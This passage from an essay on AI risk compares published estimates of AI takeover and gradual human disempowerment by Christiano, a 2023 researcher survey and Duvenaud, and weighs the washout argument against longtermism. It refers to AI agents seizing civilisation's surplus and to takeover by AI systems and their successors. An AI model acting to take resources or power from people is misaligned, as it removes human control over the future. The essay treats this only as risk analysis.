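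Duvenaud gives a reason to think the 30% in this example wouldn't fall to zero once developers had solved alignment. Competition would continue, and a civilisation that wanted to keep its surplus for people would have to go on policing agents that tried to take it. He compares this to the way a human body must keep using resources to fight cancer. Davidson and Greenblatt would answer that aligned AI could do the policing. Alignment research would then reduce both risks, and the 30% would fall too.

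### What the published probabilities count

Very few people have published separate figures for takeover and for other ways of losing the future. Christiano did so in his April 2023 post *My views on "doom"*. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15 percentage points for takeover by systems that people build themselves and 7 for a later takeover by the successors of AI systems that had not taken over.

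He also put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. That figure includes the 22% for takeover, another 9% for extinction by other causes, such as war, and 15% for failures such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. More than half of the total comes from causes other than takeover. The 15% isn't an estimate of a slow loss of control, though, because he counted only what becomes irreversible within ten years.

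Later in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". A different group of respondents estimated the chance of the same outcome happening because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these answers depend heavily on the wording.

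Duvenaud's estimate is far higher. In August 2025 he put the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, where "doom" means the destruction of much of what humanity values.

| Estimate | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 22% | AI takeover, sooner or later |
| Christiano, 2023 | 15% | Other irreversible failures within ten years of powerful AI, apart from extinction |
| Surveyed researchers, 2023 | 5% (median) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment through AI, fast or slow |
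| Duvenaud, 2025 | 70–80% | The loss of much of what humanity values by 2100, whatever the route |

Much of the gap between the 5% and 80% estimates could come from different definitions. Someone who expects most people to live comfortably but with no say in anything might count that as doom by Duvenaud's definition but hesitate to call it severe disempowerment. The rest is real disagreement. Davidson, for example, doubts that everyone would lose power even if AI were aligned. None of these figures reflects the late-2026 evidence of faster research, and none is an estimate for a process lasting centuries.

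### Do the effects of present choices wash out?

If the decline takes a long time, people today may be unable to do much about it. The *wash-out* objection holds that the effects of any present action get lost among later events, so nobody can predictably improve the distant future.

Suppose each decade brings a 5% chance of an upheaval that cancels the effect of a choice made now, such as adopting a rule that AI charters must expire. The effect then has a 90% chance of surviving 20 years, a 60% chance of surviving a century and a 0.6% chance of surviving a thousand years. A faster loss of control would therefore leave people less time to respond but make their present choices matter more, because the effects would not have to last as long.

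Schwitzgebel makes a stronger claim in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, that nobody can be justified in believing that any action now available will do a non-negligible amount of good a billion or more years from now. One of his arguments is that every action has too many possible consequences, good and bad, for anyone to guess which will dominate. He applies this even to nuclear war and human extinction. But when he presents the same view in The Latecomer, in *Don't make moral calculations based on the far future*, he allows guesses about the next hundred years and perhaps the next thousand. His objection is a serious problem for claims about millions of years of lock-in, but it doesn't rule out planning against a decline over a few centuries.

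MacAskill replies that the future won't always be as changeable as the past. Technology could remove the obstacles that defeated earlier rulers, such as death and successors with different values, and new inventions would stop upsetting society once little was left to invent. In the example above, if the chance of an upheaval halved every century, a choice's effect would have about a 36% chance of lasting forever.

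He estimates that the expected *variance* in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, leaving two thirds to be resolved in later centuries. It is as if three equally important coin tosses decided how good the future will be, and one of them landed before 2100. He thinks most of this century's reduction comes from things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI.

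His point that another species or aliens would probably replace humanity is aimed at people who think that effects wash out but make an exception for extinction. Their case for preventing extinction depends largely on human civilisation being better than its replacement, and someone who accepts that comparison has little reason to refuse to compare one human future with another. The argument works well against these people, but Schwitzgebel doesn't make an exception for extinction.

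The most serious weakness in MacAskill's reply is that an effect can last even if no one can predict whether it will be good. He sets three conditions: the effect must depend on events that could have gone otherwise, it must last, and it must predictably change the future's expected value. He argues for the first two in much more detail than the third. Rulers who never died might keep their prejudices forever, or might live long enough to learn from their mistakes. A treaty on space signed now could prevent a land grab, or it could bind people to worse terms than their better-informed successors would have written. His estimate of a third has the same gap, because it is about how much this century will settle, without addressing how much of that people can influence.

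MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may already have shaped the very long run. Their liberal values have lasted about 250 years, and AI-run institutions might one day preserve them for longer. But a lasting constitution is easy to pick out in hindsight. Many other founders wanted their constitutions to last, and a fair test would count how often such people succeeded and check whether they foresaw the effects.

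Researchers could begin such a test with a method Duvenaud describes. They would train a language model only on text written before a certain date, such as 1950, and use it to predict what came next. They could then use it to predict how particular policies would turn out and compare those predictions with what happened in the countries that adopted them. Accurate predictions would be evidence that people can foresee some effects of their choices over about 75 years, but they would provide almost no evidence about foresight over a million years.
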